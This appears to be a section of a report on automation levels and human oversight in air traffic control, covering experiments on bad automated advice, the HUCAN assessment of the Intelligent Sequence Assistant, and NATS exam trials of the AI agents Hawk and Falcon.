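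The researchers could not pool ordinary effect sizes because few of the experiments reported any. Instead, for each experiment they ranked the versions of the tool by degree of automation, ranked the results, and calculated Kendall's τ, which is +1 if the two orders agree completely and −1 if they are opposite. They counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties. Suppose an experiment compares three versions of a tool, and after a failure people do significantly worse with the most automated version than with the other two, which give equal results. In two of the three possible pairs, people do worse with the more automated version, and the third pair is a tie, so τ = −2/√(3 × 2) = −0.82. The size of the drop in performance does not affect τ.

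| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Main task, done by hand after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Workload, as users rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the drawbacks are less certain. Eleven experiments measured situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what will happen next), which fell in five, stayed the same in four and rose in two. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

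The claim that matters most for regulation came from a later analysis of six experiments that compared a tool for analysing information with one that helped to select an action. The average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. One explanation is that people remember and understand a situation better when they have to choose the action themselves. But the −0.90 average seems to rest on only two experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1.00, because the others did not measure performance after a failure.

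The boundary between analysis and action selection is also the boundary between EASA's levels 1A and 1B, and between columns B and C of LOAT. The finding therefore gives some support to EASA's decision to start a group of duties at 1B. However, HUCAN had trouble with the same boundary. The pooled experiments cannot show whether performance drops as soon as controllers are given a sorted list of landing times or only when they stop working out the order themselves.

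The 18 experiments also cannot be used to rank every pair of tools. The researchers could call one tool more automated than another only if it did at least as much at every stage. If one tool detects conflicts well but offers no advice, and another detects them poorly but ranks remedies, neither meets that condition. None of the experiments compared such a pair. EASA's scale still places the second tool higher.

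### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

The main challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who work on nuclear control rooms. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the effect with eight licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed operating procedures with a computerised support system, in a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. During the scenario, a valve in the pressure relief system failed to close.

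Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance after the failure did not appear. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, an earlier presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), gives the statistics. The effect on awareness was 0.30 in size and borderline significant (p = 0.05). However, two of the operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect. With more automation, they reported poorer cooperation with the system (effect size 0.41) and more difficulties from being out of the loop (0.20).

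Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the valve had failed but the support system had not. The stuck valve halted the automated procedure, since the conditions for its next step were missing, but the system never gave the crew a wrong instruction. In air traffic control, the equivalent would be a conflict resolver that stops offering remedies. Recommending a climb into the path of a third aircraft is a different and arguably worse kind of failure, because the controller first has to notice it.

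They also objected to how the experiment measured awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, but someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The critics thought the researchers had given too little weight to the operators' ratings, and noted that the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure.

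Their remaining objection was that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series, which gave the analysis a 94% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for, and still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This answers the objection about sample size reasonably well, but not the first objection, because the added scenarios also tested stuck valves rather than bad advice.

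Their other evidence is mixed. In an earlier experiment, automated procedures improved routine performance but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. But most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the tool. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. Experts judged that operators had probably lost touch with the process in 17 events and had not in 127. After examining the 17 more closely, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

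Jamieson and Skraaning also tried to check a classification by two process experts and a nuclear engineer, who had sorted six realistic scenarios from a 1998 experiment into high and low automation. They examined records of how often and how long each automatic device had been active, and how often operators had taken over from it by hand. They combined these figures in many ways but could not reproduce the experts' ratings, and found that almost any classification was possible. The same problem could arise when giving a single level to a whole operation, as the Master Plan does, but it is less serious for one tool whose functions the maker can list.

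In a response to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so predictions from simple tasks may not carry over. If they are right, their own result may not carry over to air traffic control. A nuclear crew works through written procedures as a team, whereas an en route controller may have to resolve several separate conflicts within minutes. The one experiment with controllers in their comparison, by Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman, showed no relationship on any measure. Its 20 controllers did somewhat better by hand than with an unreliable conflict detector, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so Jamieson and Skraaning counted it as a tie.

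### When the conflict resolver gives bad advice

In a more recent air traffic experiment, the researchers made the tool itself fail. Wickens reports combined results from 48 participants, all with air traffic control experience, who used a tool that recommended ways to resolve conflicts. They first worked through several blocks of traffic in which every recommendation was sound. Then the tool recommended a manoeuvre that would have resolved the conflict but sent the aircraft towards another one. The researchers studied responses to this first failure because later failures would not surprise participants in the same way.

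The tool clearly helped while it was right, but its first bad recommendation caused a large drop in the share of conflicts that participants resolved. Half of the participants had a display that showed the traffic from the side, with altitude on the vertical axis. An ordinary radar screen shows traffic from above, which makes it hard to picture an aircraft climbing into another's path. The side view improved routine performance slightly and made the drop after the first bad recommendation much smaller. Participants who had it also answered more questions about the state of the traffic correctly.

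This experiment is good evidence that advice can mislead experienced people, but it doesn't show that advice is riskier than analysis. Testing that would have required giving some participants a conflict detector that failed, and Wickens acknowledges that the full experiment remains to be done. The results are also awkward for regulation by level, because the tool would be 1B on EASA's scale and C2 on LOAT's with or without the side view, yet the side view made a large difference when the advice was wrong.

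### Why controllers accept or reject advice

MAHALO, a SESAR project that ended in 2022, studied how controllers respond to advice on resolving conflicts. SESAR Joint Undertaking describes the project's tool as combining deep learning and reinforcement learning, trained on data about controllers' performance and strategies. Italian and Swedish controllers used it in real-time simulations. Recordings in MAHALO's *Project Deliverables* show one controller slightly adjusting an advisory, and another rejecting an advisory and instructing the other aircraft in the conflict instead.

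The main experiment varied the solution suggested to each controller and how the screen showed it. The solution matched the controller's own style, the average style of the group, or a calculated optimum. The screen showed it as a simple line, on a diagram of the possible solutions, or on that diagram with a written explanation. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation* reports tendencies but does not give acceptance rates. Controllers often responded better to advice in their own style, but in some cases they preferred the group's solution or the optimum. Showing more of the tool's reasoning had no strong effect.

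A closer analysis grouped the controllers by the distance they had left between aircraft in an earlier test. Those who had left close to the distance the optimal tool aimed for accepted its advice at least as readily when it explained more. They also agreed with the advice more and understood it better than the other controllers did. Apparently, explanations can make controllers aware that they disagree with a tool, as well as resolve disagreements.

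This is compatible with the benefit of the side view in Wickens's experiment. MAHALO mainly measured how controllers responded to advice, while Wickens measured whether they kept aircraft apart after receiving wrong advice. According to CORDIS, a clear explanation of a poor tool should reduce acceptance. The displays also differed in content, since the side view showed the traffic itself, while MAHALO's diagram and text explained the proposed solution.

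Controllers may also reject advice for reasons that have little to do with its quality, so a rejection does not always mean that they have caught an error. MAHALO's tool always moved just one of the two aircraft, which did not suit controllers who prefer to turn both slightly. An earlier project, MUFASA, had found that controllers sometimes rejected their own previous solutions when they believed a machine had produced them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, ran simulations with 14 controllers to examine whether they reject advice because they solve the same problem differently on different days, distrust advice from a machine, or respond to how the screen presents it.

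### Nominal and effective level

A tool's nominal level is the level its design and procedures assign, while its effective level reflects how people divide the work in practice. The resolver that ranks three remedies, for example, is nominally C2 because the controller is free to choose another. If a controller always radios the first remedy on the list without checking it, the controller is only relaying the tool's decision. The effective level is then closer to C4, even though the software, the procedures and the controller's legal authority are unchanged.

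The gap can run the other way too. The arrival manager whose exact advice controllers ignored had less influence than its label suggested.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, because people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They describe three increasingly demanding kinds of oversight. A person can take over when the system reaches its limits, detect its errors and override them, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. A controller might manage the first but fail at the second, because the system signals when it needs someone to take over, while its bad advice looks much like its good advice.

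A good tool should have a high acceptance rate, so a controller who accepts nearly everything has not necessarily lost control. It matters how the controller handles the bad proposals. Suppose a resolver makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 would cause a new conflict, and two controllers each reject 30.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals rejected | 30 (3%) | 30 (3%) |
| Bad proposals rejected, out of 20 | 5 | 18 |
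| Good proposals rejected, out of 980 | 25 | 12 |
| Bad proposals that reach a pilot | 15 | 2 |

Both controllers use the tool at the same nominal level and override it at the same rate, but B is overseeing the tool while A is mostly passing on its decisions. If A would have made only ten comparable mistakes working alone, the tool has made A's sector less safe, even though A's rejections have prevented five of the tool's errors.

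### Measuring real oversight

Override rates are the easiest measure to collect, because the software can log them for every controller on every shift. They help to spot changes that someone should investigate, such as a rise in rejections from 3% to 10% in a month. They are harder to interpret as a measure of control, because they depend on the controller's vigilance and personal style, the quality of the tool, the difficulty of the traffic and the effort that a rejection takes. For example, a manufacturer could double the rate by making the "reject" button larger or the advice worse.

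It is also unclear which adjustments should count as overrides. When a MAHALO controller adjusted an advisory by a few degrees, they could have been correcting a real mistake or following a personal preference. If researchers count every adjustment as an override, a fussy controller seems more vigilant than a careful one who saw nothing wrong.

Planted errors come closer to measuring what a regulator wants to know. The researcher chooses the bad proposal, so the controller clearly should have rejected it. But controllers become more suspicious after the first planted error, so each provides only one clean result. In Wickens's experiment, about 24 people had the side view and 24 did not. If half of a group of 24 catch an error, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Even if all 24 catch it, the true miss rate could be almost 12%.

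The choice of error also affects the result. Most controllers would notice a recommendation that turns an aircraft towards a mountain. A climb that leaves four and a half miles to the next aircraft, when the minimum is five, is much harder to spot. A manufacturer that plants obvious errors will therefore report good oversight. Errors drawn from the tool's own failures in testing would be fairer, although they exclude the failures that testing missed. The error rate also matters. If one recommendation in six is bad, controllers soon learn to check, but a real tool with one bad recommendation in 10,000 would give them far less reason to.

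Detecting an error is also separate from recovering from it. A controller may reject the bad climb at once but be too slow to find another remedy, or miss the error but resolve the new conflict when it appears a minute later. Wickens counted resolved conflicts, which combines detection and recovery. That count is the better measure of safety, but a weaker measure of whether the controller was supervising the tool.

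A controller can oversee the tool only if there is enough time to check its proposals. Suppose a controller has 90 seconds to send a remedy, and other aircraft take up half of that. If checking the remedy takes 40 seconds, five are left. If a second proposal arrived in the meantime, the controller could not check both properly, regardless of who has authority under the procedures. An assessor could work this out from traffic recordings before anyone installs the tool, and the result would apply to every controller who needs the same time to check.

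But a controller who has eight minutes to check a remedy may accept it in two seconds and turn to something else, so the time available doesn't show whether the controller checked it. Response times don't reliably show this either, because a fast acceptance might come from an expert who had already thought of the same remedy, and a slow one from a controller who was busy on the telephone. Controllers' own estimates of the time they need, such as those for CODA's veto, are useful to a designer, but they don't show how many wrong actions a controller would catch in that time.

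Researchers could directly test the assumption behind regulation by level by giving some controllers a faulty detector and others a faulty resolver, each with one planted error. Suppose 70% of the first group and 50% of the second recover from the error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance threshold, the researchers would need about 93 controllers in each group, or nearly four times as many in total as in Wickens's experiment. Few trials of a single tool could recruit that many. Providers could reach that number more slowly by planting an occasional error in controllers' refresher training in simulators and pooling the results across control centres.

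## The Intelligent Sequence Assistant: assessing the whole operation

Planting errors would measure how often controllers catch a tool's mistakes, but not whether the provider has trained them to expect those mistakes or who is responsible for the ones they miss. HUCAN, the project that classified four tools on two scales, also developed a framework for assessing all of this together. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes the framework and applies it to the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a prototype for tower controllers at Alicante, Spain's busiest single-runway airport.

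### What the assistant does

ISA suggests the order in which up to three arriving or departing aircraft should use the runway next. It comes from HAIKU, a project on AI assistants in aviation. HAIKU ran from September 2022 to August 2025 with almost €5.8 million of EU funding, according to *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, an entry in TRIMIS, the European Commission's transport research database.

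A learned model predicts how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands. The developers trained one version for each runway direction on about 1,000 hours of controllers' training simulations containing roughly 10,000 landings. A conventional optimiser then calculates an order for the aircraft from these predictions, taxi times, take-off slots and wake categories.

Suppose the order is an arrival, a departure and a second arrival. If the second arrival is coming in too fast, ISA moves it ahead of the departure. The numbers on the controller's electronic flight strips blink, a magenta box marks the change, and a short text gives the reason, such as "BAW412 approaching too fast". Controllers can ask for more detail. The design draws on construal level theory, a psychological account of how people think about things more or less abstractly. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing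 explanation interfaces in operational contexts* applies it to settings where the amount of information and the time to read it are critical.

Controllers accept a new order from ISA by clearing the aircraft in that order, without pressing "accept". To reject it, they click on the departure's strip and clear the aircraft by radio, and ISA restores the old order. If they do nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the screen. A log of these events doesn't show whether a controller agreed with the new order or never noticed it.

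Stroeve and colleagues put ISA at Master Plan level 2 and EASA level 2A, because ISA proposes a specific solution and the controller keeps full authority. The Master Plan rating is easy to accept, but the EASA rating is as debatable as it was for the example arrival scheduler. ISA sends nothing to aircraft, which suggests 1B. The best argument for 2A is that ISA reorders the strips by itself and the change stands unless the controller acts.

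### The compass, the performance areas and the toolbox

The framework begins with what its developers call an assessment compass, which establishes the tool's level of automation, its maturity, the performance areas to assess and the certification objectives that apply. Assessors keep a list of the objectives they set aside, because some may become relevant as the design matures.

Maturity is measured by nine technology readiness levels and nine human readiness levels. The human readiness levels describe how far developers have prepared the equipment for its users. A large gap between the two scales is a warning sign, for example when the software is nearly finished but nobody has tested it with controllers. ISA's first prototype was at level 4 on both scales. The final prototype completed level 5. Its developers tested it in conditions that could have qualified it for level 6, but the results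 showed that it needed too many changes.

The ten performance areas are safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, and societal and environmental sustainability. Assessors rate each as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and can give two or three ratings if the evidence is inconclusive. Tolerable means that a mediocre result may be worth accepting for the sake of other areas. For ISA, the researchers left out security and both kinds of sustainability.

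The toolbox contains 15 methods, from group discussions to computer models of everyone involved in an operation. The researchers report results for ISA from seven of them.

### One missed change, followed through seven steps

Step 1 sets the objectives, scope and criteria. The criteria for ISA required each area to compare well with the tower's present operation. HAIKU's team also turned some of EASA's objectives into tests for ISA. For example, the objective on the timing of explanations became a requirement that ISA explain a sequence change with minimum delay and in progressive levels of detail.

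Step 2 describes the operation, including the people and procedures. In focus groups, controllers and supervisors had already decided who would do what and agreed that the controller's handling of emergencies would take priority over ISA's suggestions. The team then charted successive moments in a re-sequencing. For each moment, the chart shows what is really happening, what the controller probably believes, and what the software has calculated, so readers can see where these differ.

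Step 3 lists conditions that may vary. A distracted controller might not look at the strips for some time, a pilot might be slow to line up, or the wind might be unlike anything in the training data. The list also includes shift handovers and a sudden breakdown of ISA.

In step 4, assessors combine such conditions into critical scenarios. In one, an arrival is first in the order and a departure is waiting at the runway entrance. ISA predicts that the departure has time to go first and swaps the two. The controller, distracted by something near the runway, misses the blinking. The controller then looks back at the strips, is briefly confused, and clears the departure, following the order on the screen. By now the arrival is close, and its crew goes around to avoid a collision on the runway.

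A hypothetical example shows how the causes add up. Suppose ISA predicts a landing in 150 seconds, and the departure needs 100 seconds from its clearance to leave the runway. The margin is 50 seconds. If the controller hesitates for 30 seconds, the margin falls to 20. It also falls to 20 if the controller reacts at once but the prediction is 30 seconds too long. If both happen, the departure has ten seconds less than it needs. No component has failed in a way that a fault tree would record, and the controller has followed the suggestion on the screen.

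Step 5 assesses the scenario in each performance area. Some of the main issues emerged from safety scanning, a method in which one expert and a moderator took less than two hours to answer 108 questions about 22 basic criteria for safe operations. They found that nearly every topic under operational safety needed attention, including how controllers would recognise bad advice and whether they would stop checking a tool that is usually right. The team had not yet considered how ISA would cope with special cases such as an aircraft short of fuel.

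In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a group goes through a task and uses guidewords such as "not done" or "too late" to think of ways it could go wrong. Six people, three of them tower controllers who had used ISA in a simulator, did this for a day in Madrid. An unnecessary change by ISA seemed most serious to them because it could damage trust and produce a dangerous sequence. They were less worried about ISA missing a necessary change, because controllers would make it themselves, perhaps a little late. The group suggested a short grace period before ISA re-sequences, a function for accepting or rejecting its proposals, and trials in which ISA gives wrong advice.

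The controllers left the HAZOP confident that they could compensate for ISA's failures. Their confidence is encouraging, but it is not evidence that they could do so. The group also included no data scientists, so it examined what appears on the screen and not how errors arise in the model.

HAIQU, a human factors questionnaire, showed that ISA gave no indication of how uncertain its advice was. ISA warns controllers with blinking and an exclamation mark when they do something potentially unsafe. The warning may not help if the landing prediction is wrong, because the controller would be following ISA's own order and the software would calculate that there is enough time.

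The most realistic test was a simulation in the spring of 2025. Eight controllers with 3 to 17 years' experience worked one at a time in a full simulator of the Alicante tower, handling up to 40 arrivals and departures an hour. They could choose whether to use ISA. They liked it as an extra safety net and found its explanations clear, though some wanted more time to react. Several thought its sequences were too cautious to improve efficiency.

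None of this tested whether controllers would notice a wrong sequence, although the HAZOP had recommended such a test before the simulation. Even if each of the eight controllers had caught one planted error, the true miss rate could have been as high as 31%.

To assess responsibility and accountability, an expert asked a director of the air traffic company 40 questions about an imagined near-collision on the runway that the media had reported. The director said that the company would relieve the controller, suspend ISA and store its logs, and that the safety director would take charge. The company had not yet worked out how to monitor the risks of ISA or learn from its use. The director was most concerned that controllers would lose the skills they need when the tool fails.

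The liability analysis concentrated on two cases, where a controller trusts bad advice or ignores good advice. At level 2A the controller is in command, and so could be liable in either case. Stroeve and colleagues object that blame is unfair if another controller would probably have done the same, particularly when a clumsy display or poor training contributed. The scenario fits neither case well, because the distracted controller didn't decide to trust ISA; the change was already on the strips when the controller looked back.

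In step 6, the assessors combine the results. At the first design stage, the evidence was too limited to rule out any rating in the five areas they assessed. The table gives the ratings at the final stage, as the paper's text describes them, and the findings that are relevant to the scenario.

| Area | Finding | Rating at the final stage | Change to the design or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Controllers may not detect a wrong sequence | Acceptable or tolerable | Train controllers to know when advice is less reliable; show how certain it is |
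| Resilience | The landing model may not cope with real variations | Acceptable or tolerable | Develop the model with data from real operations |
| Human factors | Explanations sometimes come late, and controllers may rely on ISA too much | Acceptable or tolerable | Make changes more visible, add optional sounds, explain earlier, and work without ISA now and then |
| Accountability | The company has no method for monitoring risks in service | Acceptable or tolerable | Develop one |
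| Responsibility | Nobody has defined the developers' responsibilities | Any of the three | Define them, along with those of engineers, controllers and managers |
| Liability | A controller may be liable after following bad advice | Tolerable or unacceptable | Define the liability risks in each type of incident |
| Efficiency | The sequences are too cautious | Tolerable | Make ISA less conservative; consider adapting it to each controller |

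Step 7 deals with results that are too uncertain to support a decision. The researchers propose simulations with deliberately wrong sequences, tests of the landing model on real traffic and abnormal winds, and a computer model of the runway. This model would run the scenario many times with different reaction times and prediction errors to estimate how often an aircraft would enter the runway when it shouldn't. These are the right tests for this scenario, but they have not been done yet.

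ISA's developers and managers accepted all the proposed changes, but these may not be easy to combine. Controllers in the simulation wanted ISA to update its sequence faster, while the grace period suggested in the HAZOP would slow the updates down. A less cautious ISA would use the runway better, but in the example above it would also start with a margin of less than 50 seconds. If each controller could adjust that margin, a court might ask after an accident why the controller involved had chosen a smaller margin than a colleague. Stroeve and colleagues raise this liability problem and warn that individual settings could also complicate teamwork and training.

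### What the level still decides

The silent change of order, the simulator data and the undefined responsibilities came to light through looking at a particular tower, its controllers and their employer, and knowing that ISA is 2A would not have revealed them. The framework also shows when one feature affects several areas. For example, the missing indication of certainty is a safety problem in the scenario, and it would also matter in court if the controller could not have known that the prediction was doubtful.

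The level still helps to select the requirements. HAIQU contains 180 requirements, and the assessors used 95 of them based on ISA's level and maturity. If they had rated ISA 1B, the list would probably have been shorter, even though the missed change would have been just as dangerous. The liability analysis also starts from the level and assumes that a controller with full authority is in command.

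The level of automation has little influence on the choice of methods. Eleven of the 15 methods in the toolbox apply at every level. The other four do not apply to full automation, where there is no longer an operator to study.

The researchers also used the level to choose their test case. They passed over two other HAIKU tools, an airport safety dashboard and a chatbot for passengers, partly because level 1A would do little to challenge the framework. This was sensible for those two tools but would be a poor general rule, because a 1A conflict detector could be a harder test than ISA.

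The framework can eventually produce assurance levels as well. If the operation stays acceptable only while one element performs within a narrow range, that element needs stricter assurance, whether it is software or a person's task. Assumptions in the assessment become requirements for the next design stage. For instance, if the assessment assumed that landing time predictions are never more than 20 seconds off, the model would have to stay within that limit.

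ISA did not reach that stage because its design must first improve at its current level of maturity. The results therefore don't show whether it would meet EASA's initial limit of AL4 for supervised learning. A provider would know ISA's AI level and a good deal about its weaknesses, but not whether EASA would consider an application.

### Where the framework falls short

Like the first issue of ED-324, the framework covers only tools whose models stay fixed in operation. Stroeve and colleagues explain that if a model kept changing, assessors would have to judge whether the provider's risk management could keep up, which is harder and more uncertain.

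This exclusion is awkward for ISA. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes HAIKU's goal as assistants that "dynamically evolve based on user interactions", and the early focus groups expected controllers to give ISA feedback for continuous learning. After the simulation, the researchers concluded that, to improve efficiency, ISA would have to learn from each controller's way of working and adapt to it. A provider could avoid having ISA learn in service by letting controllers choose from a few fixed settings, but the liability problem would remain.

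Generative AI is also outside the framework, although explaining an assistant's output to controllers is an obvious use for it. ISA's explanations come from a dedicated module with defined levels of detail. A language model might phrase them more naturally, but it could also give a convincing reason unrelated to the optimiser's calculation.

Lanzi and colleagues justify leaving methods for learning assurance out of the toolbox by noting that others have recently developed many, which is reasonable for a project of HUCAN's size. But the risk in the missed-change scenario depends heavily on how often the landing prediction is off by 30 seconds, and in which winds. The assessors correctly identified the simulator data as a weakness but could not say how serious it was. HAIKU's deliverables, listed in CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, include a separate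 report on the performance of its models, and an assessor would need to bring such evidence into the framework.

The results are qualitative, which makes it hard to compare areas. Suppose a change to ISA saves three minutes of delay an hour but causes one more go-around a month. A decision-maker could weigh those figures, but would get little guidance from learning that one area moved from "tolerable" to "acceptable" while another moved the opposite way. The framework allows quantitative methods, but nobody applied them to ISA.

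It is also unclear how much the framework contributed beyond its individual methods. A team that ran the same HAZOP and simulation without it would probably have found most of the problems with the display. A team concerned only with safety and usability would have been most likely to miss issues covered by the governance interview and the liability analysis. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the framework with other approaches. Kirwan also helped to develop HAIQU, and Everdij helped to develop the safety scanning questions, so trials by outsiders would be valuable.

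Using seven methods adds less work than their number suggests. By the researchers' rough estimates, the simulation took 720 person-days (eight people for 90 days), while the other six methods together took about 75. The quicker methods can therefore help decide what the simulation should test. For ISA, they had identified the most important test, but the simulation did not include it.

### Two SESAR solutions and the experts' verdict

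HUCAN delivered its work to SESAR as two solutions. Solution 0445 is the assessment framework, and solution 0446 contains preliminary guidelines for designing highly automated systems with certification in mind. Representatives of SESAR's AI projects helped shape both in two workshops. The expert group that included EASA then reviewed the results.

The experts considered the framework sound and useful. They particularly liked that it builds certification into performance areas that aviation projects already use, so teams don't need an entirely new process. But developers and deployers found the process difficult to apply. They wanted practical instructions and a toolbox that better fits how industry validates its products. Lanzi and colleagues report no figures for these opinions. Approval from a review group is also weaker evidence than a project that used the framework and reached certification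 faster would be.

The guidelines are based on a comparison of SESAR's development process and EASA's concept paper, which overlap a good deal but serve different purposes.

| Subject | SESAR's development process | EASA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | One of several performance areas, covering benefits as well as failures | The main objective, by which EASA judges technical performance |
| Security | Covers physical and operational threats too, and rejects high remaining risks | Concentrates on information security, with no strict thresholds |
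| Human factors | Structured methods tied to the maturity of the design | Objectives, but no standard methods of assessment |
| Ethics | Concerned with how projects conduct their research | Concerned with evidence for certification |
| Measures of performance | Set in advance for all projects | Chosen by the developer for each application |
| Learning assurance | No direct counterpart | One of the main processes |

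A research team can therefore do careful work that an authority cannot use, or can use only after the team repeats it in another form. For instance, a project might pass its ethics review because volunteers gave informed consent, even if the team never considered whether the finished tool would erode controllers' skills.

Lanzi and colleagues suggest fairly modest remedies. SESAR projects could include a semi-formal description of the operational design domain in documents they already write, which EASA could later accept as evidence. EASA could recognise SESAR's security method as a means of compliance, once SESAR has added threats specific to AI. Projects could also measure how good a tool's explanations are and how well the tool and its user work together.

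The experts welcomed the comparison as useful and complete, although the researchers call it preliminary. It covers only some of the processes on each side. It also compares processes with EASA's objectives rather than with detailed certification specifications, because HUCAN left it to EASA to connect the two.

Starting the assessment early helps because late changes take more work. ATC Network's *HUCAN proposes new approach to certifying AI in air traffic management* quotes the project's coordinator, Paola Lanzi, as saying that only anticipating certification from the start can speed up adoption. ISA's developers, for example, can still replace the simulated training data before the tool reaches a real tower. If they had discovered the data's weakness during certification, they would have had to retrain the model and repeat the tests that depended on it. But EASA's guidance is still changing,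 so a team that starts early and designs closely to one issue of the concept paper may have to revise its evidence for the next.

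## AI control agents assessed by the standard for human controllers

The controllers who use ISA still issue every clearance. An agent that issues clearances itself is doing the controller's job, and there is already a regulated way to assess whether a person can do that job. Researchers in Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (the UK's main air traffic service provider), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, tried this on two AI agents, using exam exercises from NATS's course for new trainee controllers. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that neither agent passed. Their team includes a working London controller and the manager of initial training at NATS.

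### How the two agents choose instructions

The agents, Hawk and Falcon, receive the same information and can give the same instructions. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote from expert interviews, training materials and instructors' comments on practice exercises. A decision tree selects the rule that applies. The main rules keep aircraft apart, and a second set shortens routes and reduces the time aircraft spend below their cruising level. If one aircraft has to climb past another that is descending, Hawk can turn them apart with matching headings while they pass.

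Falcon instead searches for a plan that is safe and takes each aircraft efficiently to the position and level where it should leave the sector. It represents each flight as a series of waypoints with a level at each, and adjusts them with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates a batch of varied plans, scores them, and generates the next batch close to the best ones.

Neither agent contains a learned model, so neither would have an AI level under EASA's Issue 02. But both control simulated traffic without a human, as a Level 3 system would.

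The exam takes place in Medway, a fictional sector that NATS uses for training. The researchers recreated it in BluebirdDT, a digital twin (a simulation built to closely match a real operation). *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the main version of BluebirdDT, which represents the airspace of the London Area Control Centre.

A small difference in how fast an aircraft climbs could remove a conflict that the exam's designers had planned. To check for this, the researchers replayed in BluebirdDT the instructions that trainees had given in 46 recorded runs, and compared the flight paths. The average error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less horizontally and under 40 feet vertically. In the worst of the three exercises, 8% of aircraft were off by more than 2.5 miles or 500 feet. The researchers inspected those aircraft by hand to make sure their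 errors had not created or removed a conflict.

### The exam and the examiners

The Area Basic course lasts five months and includes about 30 practice exercises on a simulator. Its content comes from UK Regulation 2015/340, the British version of the EU regulation on controllers' licences. NATS tests 39 of the required objectives through practical exercises. In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers adapted these for software and called the result Machine Basic Training.

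Instructors grade trainees on six competencies. The adapted exam keeps safety, controlling (turning, climbing and descending aircraft effectively), planning, and coordination (delivering each aircraft to the next sector as agreed). It leaves out communication and human factors.

Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but NATS holds back the exam exercises. Each agent controlled three 30-minute exam exercises. A college instructor watched each run, graded every competency on a four-point scale and recorded the reasons. A certified assessor then considered the reports together and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark, but a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency.

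The researchers also tested whether instructors agree with one another. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, was 0.64, far better than chance but too low for one instructor's grade to settle a borderline case. Instructors were about as consistent on agents as on trainees. This is reassuring about the grading, but agreement that a run was good doesn't show that instructors are right about what it predicts.

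### Results

The first round took place in January 2025. The developers then revised Hawk, and the examiners tested it again in August.

| Agent and round | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Hawk, January | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Hawk, August | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The safety failures are the most informative result because counting only losses of separation would have missed them. The assessors reported no such loss by either agent in their comments.

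NATS teaches trainees to *ensure* separation as well as maintain it. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb from 30,000 to 36,000 feet and will cross the path of another at 34,000. The first aircraft might be predicted to reach 35,000 feet two minutes before they cross. Clearing it straight to 36,000 would probably work, but if the pilot responds late or the aircraft climbs slowly, the two could meet. A controller who clears it only to 33,000 feet has ensured separation, since the aircraft stay at least 1,000 feet apart even if the radio fails. The assessor found several situations where Falcon had not ensured separation. The comments on Hawk list six such failures and one unsafe clearance.

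Hawk's January coordination failure was more visible. Three aircraft missed their exit levels, one by enough to involve two other sectors above. The assessor noted that Hawk had not tried to put this aircraft into an orbit while it lost height. In August every aircraft met its agreed level, and the assessor saw Hawk positioning aircraft early to leave room for later climbs and descents.

The improvement may be partly specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so the August round apparently reused those from January. The developers had received detailed comments on Hawk's performance in these exercises, and a revision that fixes the problems found there may improve its performance less in new ones.

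Richard Cannon, a NATS researcher, gave a more favourable account of the first round in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*. The team had limited how far ahead one agent, which he doesn't name, could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and this hurt its long-term planning. Cannon attributed this to processing power and considered the agent's method and logic sound. An examiner still has to fail the agent, because a plan must be ready in time to direct the aircraft.

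### What the grades add to a level of automation

The table supports competence-based assessment. In both January and August, Hawk chose and issued instructions without a human, so any scale based on the division of work would give both versions the same level. Yet one version failed everything and the other failed only safety. A regulator can use a level to see how much depends on the agent's competence, and the exam is an attempt to measure that competence.

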